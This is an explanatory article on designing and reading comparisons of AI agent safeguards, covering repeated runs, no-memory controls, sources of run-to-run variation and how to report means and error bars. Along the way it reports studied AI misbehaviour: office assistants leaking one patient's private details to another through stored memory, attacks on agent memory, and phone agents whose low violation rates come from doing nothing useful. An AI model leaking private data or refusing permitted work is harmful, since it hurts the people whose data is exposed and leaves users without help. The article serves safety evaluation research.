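# Repeated runs and no-memory controls in comparisons of agent safeguards

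## Agents, memory, safeguards and repeated runs

A safeguard comparison tests whether an added component makes an AI agent break fewer rules. Researchers give the agent the same tasks with and without the component and count the violations each time. Because an agent often acts differently when given the same task twice, a difference between the two counts may be due to chance. Repeating the comparison shows how large such chance differences are. When an agent keeps memory from one task to the next, some of its violations come from what it has stored, and some would have happened anyway. To tell these apart, researchers add a no-memory control, which is the same agent with its stored memory removed.

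### What happens in an episode

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software, called a harness or scaffold, acts on that text, for example by searching a calendar, editing a file or sending an email. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle: the agent observes its surroundings, may look something up in memory, computes an action, receives feedback, may update its memory, and starts again. The harness also affects the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

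Suppose an office assistant has to answer a patient who wants to move an appointment. The harness gives the model the instruction, the patient's email and a list of tools. The model writes a request to search the calendar. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This continues until the model sends a reply and stops. One attempt at one task is called an episode. Episodes can be long. In *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a set of workplace tasks, the median was 22 tool calls per attempt, and 41 when the harness kept prompting the agent to finish.

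A program, another language model or a person then grades the episode. The grader can look at the transcript (everything the agent wrote and did) or the outcome (the state the agent left things in). The transcript and outcome can disagree. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

A run is one complete pass of one agent configuration over all the tasks of a benchmark, so a benchmark of 100 tasks yields 100 episodes per run. Authors use these words loosely. Anthropic's guide uses "trial" to mean an episode. Lee and colleagues use "run" to mean an episode and report 13,968 of them, but they tried each combination of model, task and condition only once, so each configuration had only one run in the sense defined here.

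Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, stresses that a score can cover hundreds of tasks and still come from a single run. Jarmak's example is about coding agents, but like a comparison of safeguards, it measures the difference between two configurations on one set of tasks. One configuration led the other by 0.054 on five tasks, but the lead fell to 0.0035 when Jarmak ran the tasks three times per configuration. A single task with a gap of 0.300 had accounted for all of the original lead, and that task showed no gap when repeated.

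Researchers often number their runs by seed, the number that a random number generator starts from. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. When the model runs on a company's servers, the researcher usually does not control every source of randomness, and "seed 3" may only mean the third repetition. *MemGuard* (2026), which tests a method for managing agent memory, reports results over five seeded runs with the same tasks, memory budget and text-generation settings. Readers cannot tell from the word "seeded" alone whether running seed 3 again would reproduce the same actions.

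### Memory within a task and across tasks

During an episode, the harness keeps the agent's earlier steps in the text that the model reads before each action. Hu and colleagues call this inside-trial memory. Cross-trial memory outlasts the episode. The harness or the agent writes notes, summaries or whole conversations to a file or database, and in later episodes the agent retrieves whatever seems relevant to the new task. In experiments of this kind, removing an agent's "memory" means removing only the cross-trial part, so the agent can still see everything that has happened in its current task.

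People add cross-trial memory to agents because it helps. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without it that relearns the layout of the code every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. On one benchmark Du cites, where later sessions depended on earlier ones, replacing an agent that actively managed its memory with one that had only a long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. But an agent's decisions determine what it records, and those records shape its later decisions, so one bad entry can spoil many steps.

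Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied office assistants whose memory builds up over thousands of separate tasks. They describe an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's history of heart disease. Later, Patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication. The assistant retrieves Patient A's records, which resemble the query, and copies details from them into its reply to Patient B. Nobody attacks the system, and no memory operation malfunctions. The study compared eight memory designs with a control named NullMemory, which retrieves nothing, so its violations cannot come from stored memory.

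### Safeguards, and why they need two scores

A safeguard is a component added to an agent to reduce harmful or forbidden actions. Many safeguards sit between the model and its tools. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrails that take the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's proposed action as input, then allow or block the action before it runs.

A memory safeguard acts earlier, on what the agent stores or retrieves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose a monitor that examines the retrieved items before the model writes its reply. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect items, answer without memory, or send the case to verification. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested simpler remedies, including a tool for correcting misleading memories and safety guidelines in the prompt. In the first round, the guidelines lowered the average attack success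 rate from 76.2% to 55.5% on question answering but failed entirely on workflow tasks.

The usual measure of harm is the violation rate, the share of episodes in which the agent breaks a stated safety rule. Its accuracy depends on the grader. For agents with access to files, Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique strings in credential files and counted a violation whenever one appeared in the agent's output, a check that requires little judgment. For the office assistants, they used a language model to judge whether replies leaked private information, made unauthorized commitments or gave harmful guidance, and then had a human annotator check 855 pairs of replies. The judge marked 287 replies unsafe with memory and 114 without, while the annotator marked 177 and 83. The judge's errors thus nearly doubled the gap between the two arms, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat their reported rates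 of memory-induced violations as upper bounds.

Even with a perfect grader, a useless agent can have a low violation rate. An agent that refuses every task breaks no rules, and neither does one that clicks around aimlessly. Evaluators therefore need to measure task success too. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone-use agents at moments when the next tap could do harm. AutoGLM 9B and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely at similar rates, in 9.5% and 10.4% of cases. But Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%; in the other 71.5% of its cases, AutoGLM did nothing useful. These figures cover single actions. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in whole episodes, where gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool at all. They could tell because they included versions of the tasks with no rule to break, on which a cautious but competent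 agent should do the work.

Papers disagree on how to score a refusal. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusing is not safe for an agent, because it strands the user, and that the safe behavior is usually to do the task within the authority granted. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, likewise gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there is a clear safe way to finish the task. In the tasks of Lee and colleagues, however, the agent can fully meet the goal only by breaking the rule, so stopping short is the right result. *BARC-Bench* (2026) has a separate category, deferral, for an agent that stops and asks the user before it has done anything unsafe. A low success count can therefore mean incompetence or good judgment, and a reader needs to know whether the tasks could be completed safely.

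Safeguards can differ greatly in how they affect safety and task success. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports on guardrails that enforce rules in ordinary code. Without them, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of episodes. The guardrails made those violations impossible by construction, and task success did not fall. In OSGuard, the strongest guardrail had a more modest effect. It lowered the share of tasks completed unsafely from 37.8% to 33.3%, while the share completed safely stayed at 62.2%. The suite has 45 tasks, so unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the count varies between runs of the same unchanged agent.

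### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An office-assistant agent works through a benchmark of 100 tasks (emails, scheduling, memos) under a rule against passing one person's private information to another. Every task can be completed without breaking the rule. The experiment compares three configurations, called arms. In the no-memory arm, nothing carries over from earlier tasks. In the unguarded-memory arm, the agent uses its stored memory with no safeguard. In the guarded-memory arm, a safeguard filters what the agent retrieves from memory. All three arms use the same model, tools, prompt and budget. Each arm does five runs of the 100 tasks, for a total of 500 episodes.

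| Violations per 100 tasks | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Unguarded memory | 20 | 27 | 23 | 18 | 22 |
| Guarded memory | 13 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 16 |

With 100 tasks, each count is also a percentage, so the no-memory arm has a violation rate of 8% in run 1. The run numbers are only labels. Run 2 of one arm and run 2 of another share only the 100 tasks, so shuffling the counts within a row would change nothing. The table leaves out task success, which a real comparison would have to report, because a safeguard that made the agent refuse much of its work could produce the same guarded row.

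Comparing guarded with unguarded memory shows whether the safeguard reduces violations, and in this table every guarded run has fewer violations than every unguarded one. Checking whether the safeguard brings violations back to the no-memory level requires comparing guarded memory with no memory, and those results overlap. Someone who had made only run 2 would have seen 9 violations with guarded memory and 10 with none, and might have concluded that the safeguard removes all the risk from memory. Run 1 had 13 violations with guarded memory and 8 with none. A study with only guarded and unguarded arms can show a reduction, but not how much of the risk from memory remains.

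### These tasks, or tasks like them

Both questions have two versions. The fixed-benchmark question is which arm does better on exactly these 100 tasks, and the new-task question is which arm would do better on other office tasks of the same kind. The evidence on one version can be much stronger than on the other.

If the question is only about the benchmark's 100 tasks, all the uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and enough runs would make it as small as needed. If the question is about new tasks, the 100 tasks are a sample. Suppose 15 of them involve patients with similar names, where stored notes do the most damage, and such cases are much rarer in the practice's ordinary mail. A thousand runs over the same tasks would measure performance on the benchmark very precisely, but they wouldn't correct for its excess of similar names. To learn about ordinary mail, the experimenters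 would need more tasks or a better selection.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has official terms for this distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, adds that estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for the choice of questions, and that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A violation rate is a share of yes-or-no results, like accuracy, so the same distinction applies. The invented safeguard could beat unguarded memory beyond doubt on these 100 tasks, yet it could remain uncertain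 whether it does so for office work in general.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested their assistants on randomly drawn inputs and on a harder set, drawn from inputs that had led at least one memory design to produce a violation in a pilot. More inputs from the harder set would make the estimate for violation-prone requests more precise, but would not help estimate how often violations occur in daily use. Jarmak limits the conclusion of the coding comparison to the five tasks it used.

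If the invented office assistant ran in only one harness, neither version would show that its safeguard works in another, even with more runs or more tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliable their rankings were, on a scale where 1 means no noise. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves, which should hold when the harness changes, scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most about 0.10. These data concern task success, so the figures should not be applied directly to violation rates, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards.

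## Why identical runs end differently

In the invented example, the office assistant with unguarded memory broke the privacy rule 18 times in one run and 27 times in another, on the same 100 tasks and in the same harness. Such differences can come from the model, the computers that run it, the tools, a simulated user, the grader or the memory. Researchers often try to remove these differences by fixing a seed, but this removes only some of them.

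### Choosing the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw, with higher temperatures giving unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

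Reusing the same seed repeats these draws if the probabilities stay the same and the researcher controls the random number generator. Customers of hosted models usually don't control it. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reports that most providers' interfaces either lack a seed setting or fail to keep results the same when the infrastructure changes.

Scores can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where tokens are not drawn at random and so a seed has nothing to fix. When Potatmitis and colleagues repeated reasoning problems at several temperatures, scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Some of the variation must therefore come from something other than random sampling.

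### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. Greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another.

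The order of the additions changes because servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the hardware divides up the sums. Other users' requests can therefore change an agent's next word. *Stochastic CHAOS* credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a primary reason hosted models seem to behave randomly.

Setting a seed does not affect rounding, but more precise arithmetic reduces rounding errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The same model gave different outputs in different combinations, but using 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation. These numbers need twice the memory of the 16-bit formats that the study tested.

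### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing bugs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's results vary across identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues on which unit tests decide whether the agent succeeded. The experiment involved no language-model judge, simulated user or memory from earlier tasks, so the variation came from the model, the machines running it and the tools. The scores measure success at coding, not rule-breaking, but like violation rates they are shares of yes-or-no outcomes.

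The researchers tested three models, each with two harnesses. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model that the researchers accessed through its maker's servers. They designed one harness, nano-agent, to be minimal, while the other, R2E-Gym, had more features. They ran each pair at the model's recommended temperature and again at 0. They completed ten full runs of each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 episodes.

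The table shows the mean share of issues solved over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation across runs in percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical run was from the mean.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
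| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues used them to estimate how many runs a comparison needs. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 solved 19.8% of the issues in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Someone who thought those two runs came from different agents could have reported an improvement of more than five points.

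The standard deviation was no lower at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs, and it was higher in four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so the increases may be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that temperature 0 makes agents more consistent. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's solve rate by 11 points in one harness and about 15 in the other. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 for a cleaner comparison of safeguards may therefore test a weaker agent whose results vary just as much.

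Bjarnason and colleagues compared the transcripts of repeated runs token by token and found that they usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, so greedy decoding delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it.

A difference of one token can grow because the token becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything that follows, including its next command, and a different command returns a different result. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to make Paginator, a class in the web framework Django, easier to loop over. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched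 a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task. These runs show that an agent can both fail and succeed at a task with the same settings, but a single pair can't prove that the phrasing decided the outcome, since later tokens could also differ by chance.

### The tasks that change verdict

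The spread between runs comes entirely from tasks that the agent solves in some attempts but not others, and there can be many of these. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the issues on average at its recommended temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so 37.4% would sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

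Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found a similar pattern in a much smaller coding benchmark. Its 32 cases are 16 scenarios, each played with both a neutral and a rude simulated user. They ran one agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, five times without changing anything. Automatic checks passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time. The other 16 cases, half of the benchmark, changed verdict between runs, though the paper calls them "a small set of unstable points".

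The overall score hid most of this. It averages the automatic checks with five scores from language-model judges. Over the five runs, it had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94. The automatic checks make up one sixth of the score but accounted for 60.5% of its variance (the square of the standard deviation). An average can stay steady while individual verdicts change, because cases that go from pass to fail can offset cases that go from fail to pass. The same could happen with a violation rate, since two runs of the office assistant with 22 violations each might have broken the rule on quite different tasks.

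### Changes behind a hosted model

When an agent uses a hosted model, the provider can change the hardware, the software or the model itself, and fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. Scores can also depend heavily on where a model is hosted. In *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on the researchers' own machines but 60.6 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation of the five repeated runs. Kimi K2.6, also reached through OpenRouter, came last, but the transcripts suggest that the service mishandled tool requests. The tools usually worked when the agent sent its requests in a simpler form.

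Providers also withdraw models. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, repeated an earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 had answered the questions. That model had since been deprecated, so the rerun had to use Claude Sonnet 4.6. One score fell from 0.60 to 0.43, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across three seeds, so the old and new numbers could not be compared directly. In a safeguard study, if the no-memory runs took place in March and the guarded runs in June, the difference between their results would include the effects of anything the provider changed in between. Repeating each arm five times within its own month would not reveal the problem.

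### Tools and the environment

The machines that run an agent's commands can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Engineers gave the same model and harness six different allowances of computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks under the strict limits and 0.5% without limits. Under the strict limits, these errors often occurred because the system shut down the agent's workspace when it exceeded its allowance, even for a moment.

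Generous limits also let agents use methods that would otherwise fail. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some agents first install a large collection of Python packages. Under tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. The effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

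Limits that stay the same throughout a study affect every run alike. Limits that vary from run to run add noise, and they bias the comparison when one arm gets better machines than another. Conditions can also change without anyone intending it. Anthropic reports that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it has not measured this effect. It suggests running evaluations at several times and on several days. In a comparison of safeguards, it also makes sense to alternate the arms so that slow servers don't affect only one of them. A seed can fix the random choices that a simulated environment makes, such as which emails are in the inbox, but it doesn't control how fast the servers respond.

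### Simulated users

Some benchmarks use a language model to play the user. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 258 tasks, the simulated user sends the agent images, sometimes gives it wrong details and sometimes changes its request halfway through. Even if a seed fixes this model's random draws, its replies still depend on what the agent has just written, so two runs diverge once the agent words one message differently.

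Simulated users also make mistakes, such as leaving out a request or contradicting themselves. Ma and colleagues had a judge look for such mistakes and recalculated the results without the affected tasks. This removed 30 tasks for Claude 4.5 Opus, the strongest agent, and 72 for GLM 4.6V. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but GPT-5.4 and KIMI 2.6, which had tied at 41.5%, moved to 45.8% and 41.3%.

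Discarding these tasks means that each agent is scored on a different set, selected partly by its own behavior. The simulated user failed more often with agents that did badly, which Ma and colleagues attribute largely to incoherent agents confusing it. A safeguard that made an agent refuse abruptly might confuse the simulated user in the same way, and the discarded episodes would then differ between the guarded and unguarded arms.

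### The judge

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same transcript. To measure this, Ma and colleagues had the judge grade one fixed set of transcripts three times. They also repeated the whole experiment three times for two agents, with a fresh environment, user and agent each time. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 points when only the grading was repeated and 1.21 points when the whole experiment was repeated. For KIMI 2.6, the figures were 0.79 and 0.70.

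Each full repeat also includes a grading, so the variance across full repeats should be the judge's variance plus that of everything else. For GPT-5.4, subtracting 0.95² from 1.21² leaves 0.56, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.75 points for the agent, user and environment together. By this estimate, the judge caused more than half of the variance. But the same subtraction for KIMI 2.6 gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repeats are too few to divide the noise precisely, though they suggest that the judge's share was not small.

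A judge that runs on the researcher's own machines with a fixed seed should repeat its verdict on an identical transcript, apart from rounding effects, but that verdict can still be wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded on 48.8% of tasks according to the usual judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but on 53.5% according to Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% according to a Qwen model. Repeated runs with a single judge would not reveal this disagreement. When ordinary code can check the outcome, as with the unique strings that Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted in credential files, there is no judge noise. If a safeguard relies on a language model, its decisions can vary in the same way as a judge's.

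### Building the memory

An agent with memory also varies because the memory itself can differ. Before researchers can test the agent, it has to work through earlier tasks and store what it learned. All the randomness described so far can affect those tasks too, so two builds made from the same tasks with the same settings may contain different notes. For example, one build of the office assistant's memory might include a detailed note on Patient A that later matches many other patients' questions, while another might have no such note.

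Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, express the process as a formula. After task $t$, the memory is

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, z_t, \omega_t),$$

where $U$ is the procedure that updates the memory, $m_{t-1}$ is the memory before the task, $z_t$ is the record of the episode and $\omega_t$ stands for randomness in the update itself. Their agents trade in a simulated market. At fixed points, Lin and colleagues freeze a copy of the memory and test it on new episodes. Repeating such a test shows how much the agent's use of one particular memory varies. It can't show how much the memories vary, because every repeat starts from the same notes.

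Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers built the office assistant's memory five times, and that the long-run violation rates with these builds were 16%, 19%, 22%, 25% and 28%. A team that made only the first build and tested it five times might see 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 violations, with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The team could not tell from these seemingly precise results that the average over all five builds is 22%.

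In general, if a study makes $B$ builds and tests each of them $R$ times, the variance of its mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{build}}^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{BR},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{build}}$ is the standard deviation between builds and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ the standard deviation between tests of the same build. More tests per build reduce only the second term. In the example, $\sigma_{\text{build}}$ is about 4.7 and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ about 1.6. Five tests of one build give a mean that is typically off by 4.8 points, while one test of each of five builds gives a mean that is typically off by 2.2. Both plans use five test runs, though the second also has to pay for four more builds.

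A run of an agent with memory should therefore start with an empty memory and include building it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, rebuilt the memory for each of three trials, and on some tasks the results varied far more than they did without memory. A single build is enough only when the question is about that build, for example when a company wants to check the memory file it is about to deploy. Fixing a seed for the build doesn't help with the general question, because if it worked perfectly, it would produce the same memory five times.

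The no-memory arm has no build, so its spread comes from testing alone. That spread may be much smaller than in the two memory arms, so researchers can't use it to estimate theirs. The memory arms can share builds if the safeguard only filters what the agent retrieves. Researchers can then test each build with and without the safeguard, so that an unusually bad build affects both arms. If the safeguard also changes what the agent stores, each arm needs its own builds.

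How much the results vary depends on the design of the memory. *MemCode* (2026) reports six repeats of a system that answers questions about long conversations, using a hosted model at temperature 0. The number of correct answers ranged only from 1,199 to 1,212 out of 1,540, or 0.84 percentage points. The paper lists the provider's servers, the writing of memories, the answers and the judge as possible causes. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports more variation for an agent that retrieved stored text by similarity, which succeeded on 45%, 90% and 75% of one set of tasks in three seeded runs. These tasks involved facts that had changed, and the retrieved text could contain both old and new versions, so success depended on whether the agent chose the right one. With written summaries as memories, success on the same kinds of task was always at least 80%. Neither study measured safety violations,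 but the contrast is a reason not to reuse a standard deviation measured on a different memory system.

### The order of the tasks

When an agent stores memories as it works, the order of its tasks determines which memories it has for each one. For example, Patient A's details can leak into a reply to Patient B only if A's appointment comes before B's question. Without memory, the order should make no difference because nothing carries over from one task to the next.

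*Speculate with Memory* (2026) studies a component that predicts an agent's next step to save time. It replays the same recorded episodes for every version of the component, which removes variation from the agent. On some benchmarks, the study repeated the test with three independent task orders, and the standard deviations of the component's accuracy were between 0.29 and 1.23 points. Part of that spread may come from randomness in the component rather than from the task order.

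Orders that differ systematically can have larger effects. *LifeMem* (2026) compared a stream in which similar tasks were grouped together with one in random order. An agent using GPT-4o-mini scored 44.13 on the grouped stream and 39.63 on the random one, and an agent using a DeepSeek model scored 48.02 and 44.34. An office where similar requests arrive together may therefore get different results from one where the same requests arrive mixed.

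A seed can remove this variation completely by giving every run the same shuffled order. But that order is arbitrary, and the standard deviation across the runs then leaves out the effect of order, just as it leaves out differences between builds when there is only one build. The standard deviation includes this effect only if each run has its own order and starts with its own empty memory. *EASE* (2026) used this design for six orders of the same 120 household tasks. Each new order means repeating the whole sequence of retrieval, updates and tests, and *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) gives this extra work as its reason for running most of its main experiments in one fixed order.

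## What a mean and a standard deviation over runs say

Papers usually summarize repeated runs with an entry such as 10.0 ± 1.6. The first number is the mean, and the second may measure either how much the runs differed or how precisely they estimate the mean. Readers often have to work out which. In either case, the second number reflects only uncertainty about results on the same benchmark tasks. Uncertainty about results on new tasks can be several times larger.

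### From five runs to an interval

In the invented example, the agent without memory committed 8, 10, 9, 12 and 11 violations on its 100 tasks, a mean of 10. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from that mean. To compute it, subtract the mean from each count (−2, 0, −1, 2, 1), square the differences, add them up, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root:

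$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(x_r-\bar{x})^2} = \sqrt{\frac{4+0+1+4+1}{4}} \approx 1.6$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs, $x_r$ the count in run $r$ and $\bar{x}$ the mean. The runs lie closer to their own mean than to the unknown long-run mean, and dividing by $R-1$ instead of $R$ compensates for this.

More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation but don't shrink it, because the agent's results vary as much as before. They do make the estimate of the mean more precise. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here $1.6/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.7$. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that the standard deviation reflects the dispersion of the data and the standard error reflects the precision of the mean.

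A 95% confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard error to each side of the mean. If researchers repeated the whole five-run study many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the long-run mean. The multiplier is 1.96 with many runs, but it has to be larger with few, because the standard deviation is then a rough estimate (very rough with only three runs). It comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten. For the agent without memory, the interval is 10.0 ± 2.78 × 0.7, or about 8.0 to 12.0.

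| Violations per 100 tasks | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 8.0 to 12.0 |
| Unguarded memory | 22.0 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 17.8 to 26.2 |
| Guarded memory | 13.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 9.6 to 16.4 |

These intervals require independent runs whose scores roughly follow a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the scores of their 12 coding configurations for normality, and 11 passed. With ten runs each, the test would detect only large departures from normality, so passing it is only weak evidence that the scores are roughly normal.

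Comparing two arms requires an interval for the difference between them. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Unguarded memory led to 9 more violations than guarded memory, with a standard error of 1.9 and a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 13.5, so the safeguard reduces violations on these tasks. Guarded memory led to 3 more violations than no memory, with a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 6.4. The five runs are therefore compatible with the safeguard removing all of the risk from memory or leaving six extra violations per hundred tasks.

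### Three meanings of ±

For the agent without memory, a paper could correctly print 10.0 ± 1.6 (the standard deviation), 10.0 ± 0.7 (the standard error) or 10.0 ± 2.0 (half the width of the 95% interval). A reader who mistakes one for another can reach the wrong conclusion. For example, if a chart shows bars of one standard error, the bar for guarded memory runs from 11.8 to 14.2 and the bar for no memory from 9.3 to 10.7. The bars don't overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

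Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that when AI companies' charts have error bars at all, the bars almost always show one standard error, often without a clear label. People tend to read an error bar as nearly certain to contain the true value, but with a large sample, a bar of one standard error contains it only about 68% of the time. With three observations this falls to 58%, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, and for five runs the t distribution gives 63%.

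Writing 10.0 ± 1.6 as 10.0 (1.6) does not help much, because the number in brackets could still be either a standard deviation or a standard error. *“Mean ± SEM” or “Mean (SD)”?* (2010), a letter to a pharmacology journal, recommends dropping the ± sign and putting the standard deviation in brackets, while *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends brackets for the standard error.

A paper's caption or methods section should state whether the number after ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tells contributors to specify this, along with the source of variation that the error bar captures. If a paper doesn't, readers can recompute the number from the individual scores, and even the best and worst scores can be enough to identify it. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% ±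 1.0 of the issues over ten runs, with a worst run of 18.2% and a best of 21.4%. If 1.0 were the standard error, the standard deviation would be about 3.2, as large as the distance between the best and worst runs. That is impossible, so 1.0 must be the standard deviation, as their column heading confirms.

Readers can also compare a reported error bar with $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the score as a fraction and $N$ is the number of tasks. For a 10% violation rate on 100 tasks, this gives 3.0 percentage points. If the two match exactly, the error bar probably comes from the score and the number of tasks alone, in which case it doesn't measure variation between runs.

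In a safeguard comparison, all the arms usually break the rule sometimes. The dispute is over how often, and looking at one transcript won't settle that, so the comparison needs statistics over repeated runs. The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that such statistics are worth the trouble. In *standard error of what now* (2025), he mocks the NeurIPS rules as arbitrary and points out that some benchmarks have only a few dozen questions. He argues that it is interesting if a machine solves even one hard problem, and that readers can simply look at the answers. He is right about feats that nobody thought possible, and reading the transcripts is good advice in any case.

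### Differences between tasks and randomness within them

The standard error of 0.7 measures how much the mean would vary if the agent repeated the same 100 tasks. Estimating how much it would vary with other tasks requires the results for individual tasks.

On each task $i$, the agent has a long-run chance $p_i$ of breaking the rule. Suppose the agent without memory always breaks it on 7 of the 100 tasks, breaks it one time in six on 18 others, and never breaks it on the other 75. Its long-run violation rate is then (7 + 18/6)/100 = 10%, and its standard deviation across runs is 1.6 points, as in the table.

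Two quantities summarize this pattern. The between-task variance, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of the chances $p_i$ and measures how much the tasks differ. The second quantity, $\mu_w$, is the average of the within-task variances, which for a yes-or-no outcome are $p_i(1-p_i)$. This variance is zero if the agent always or never breaks the rule on a task and largest when the chance is one half. In the example, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.065 and $\mu_w$ is 0.025.

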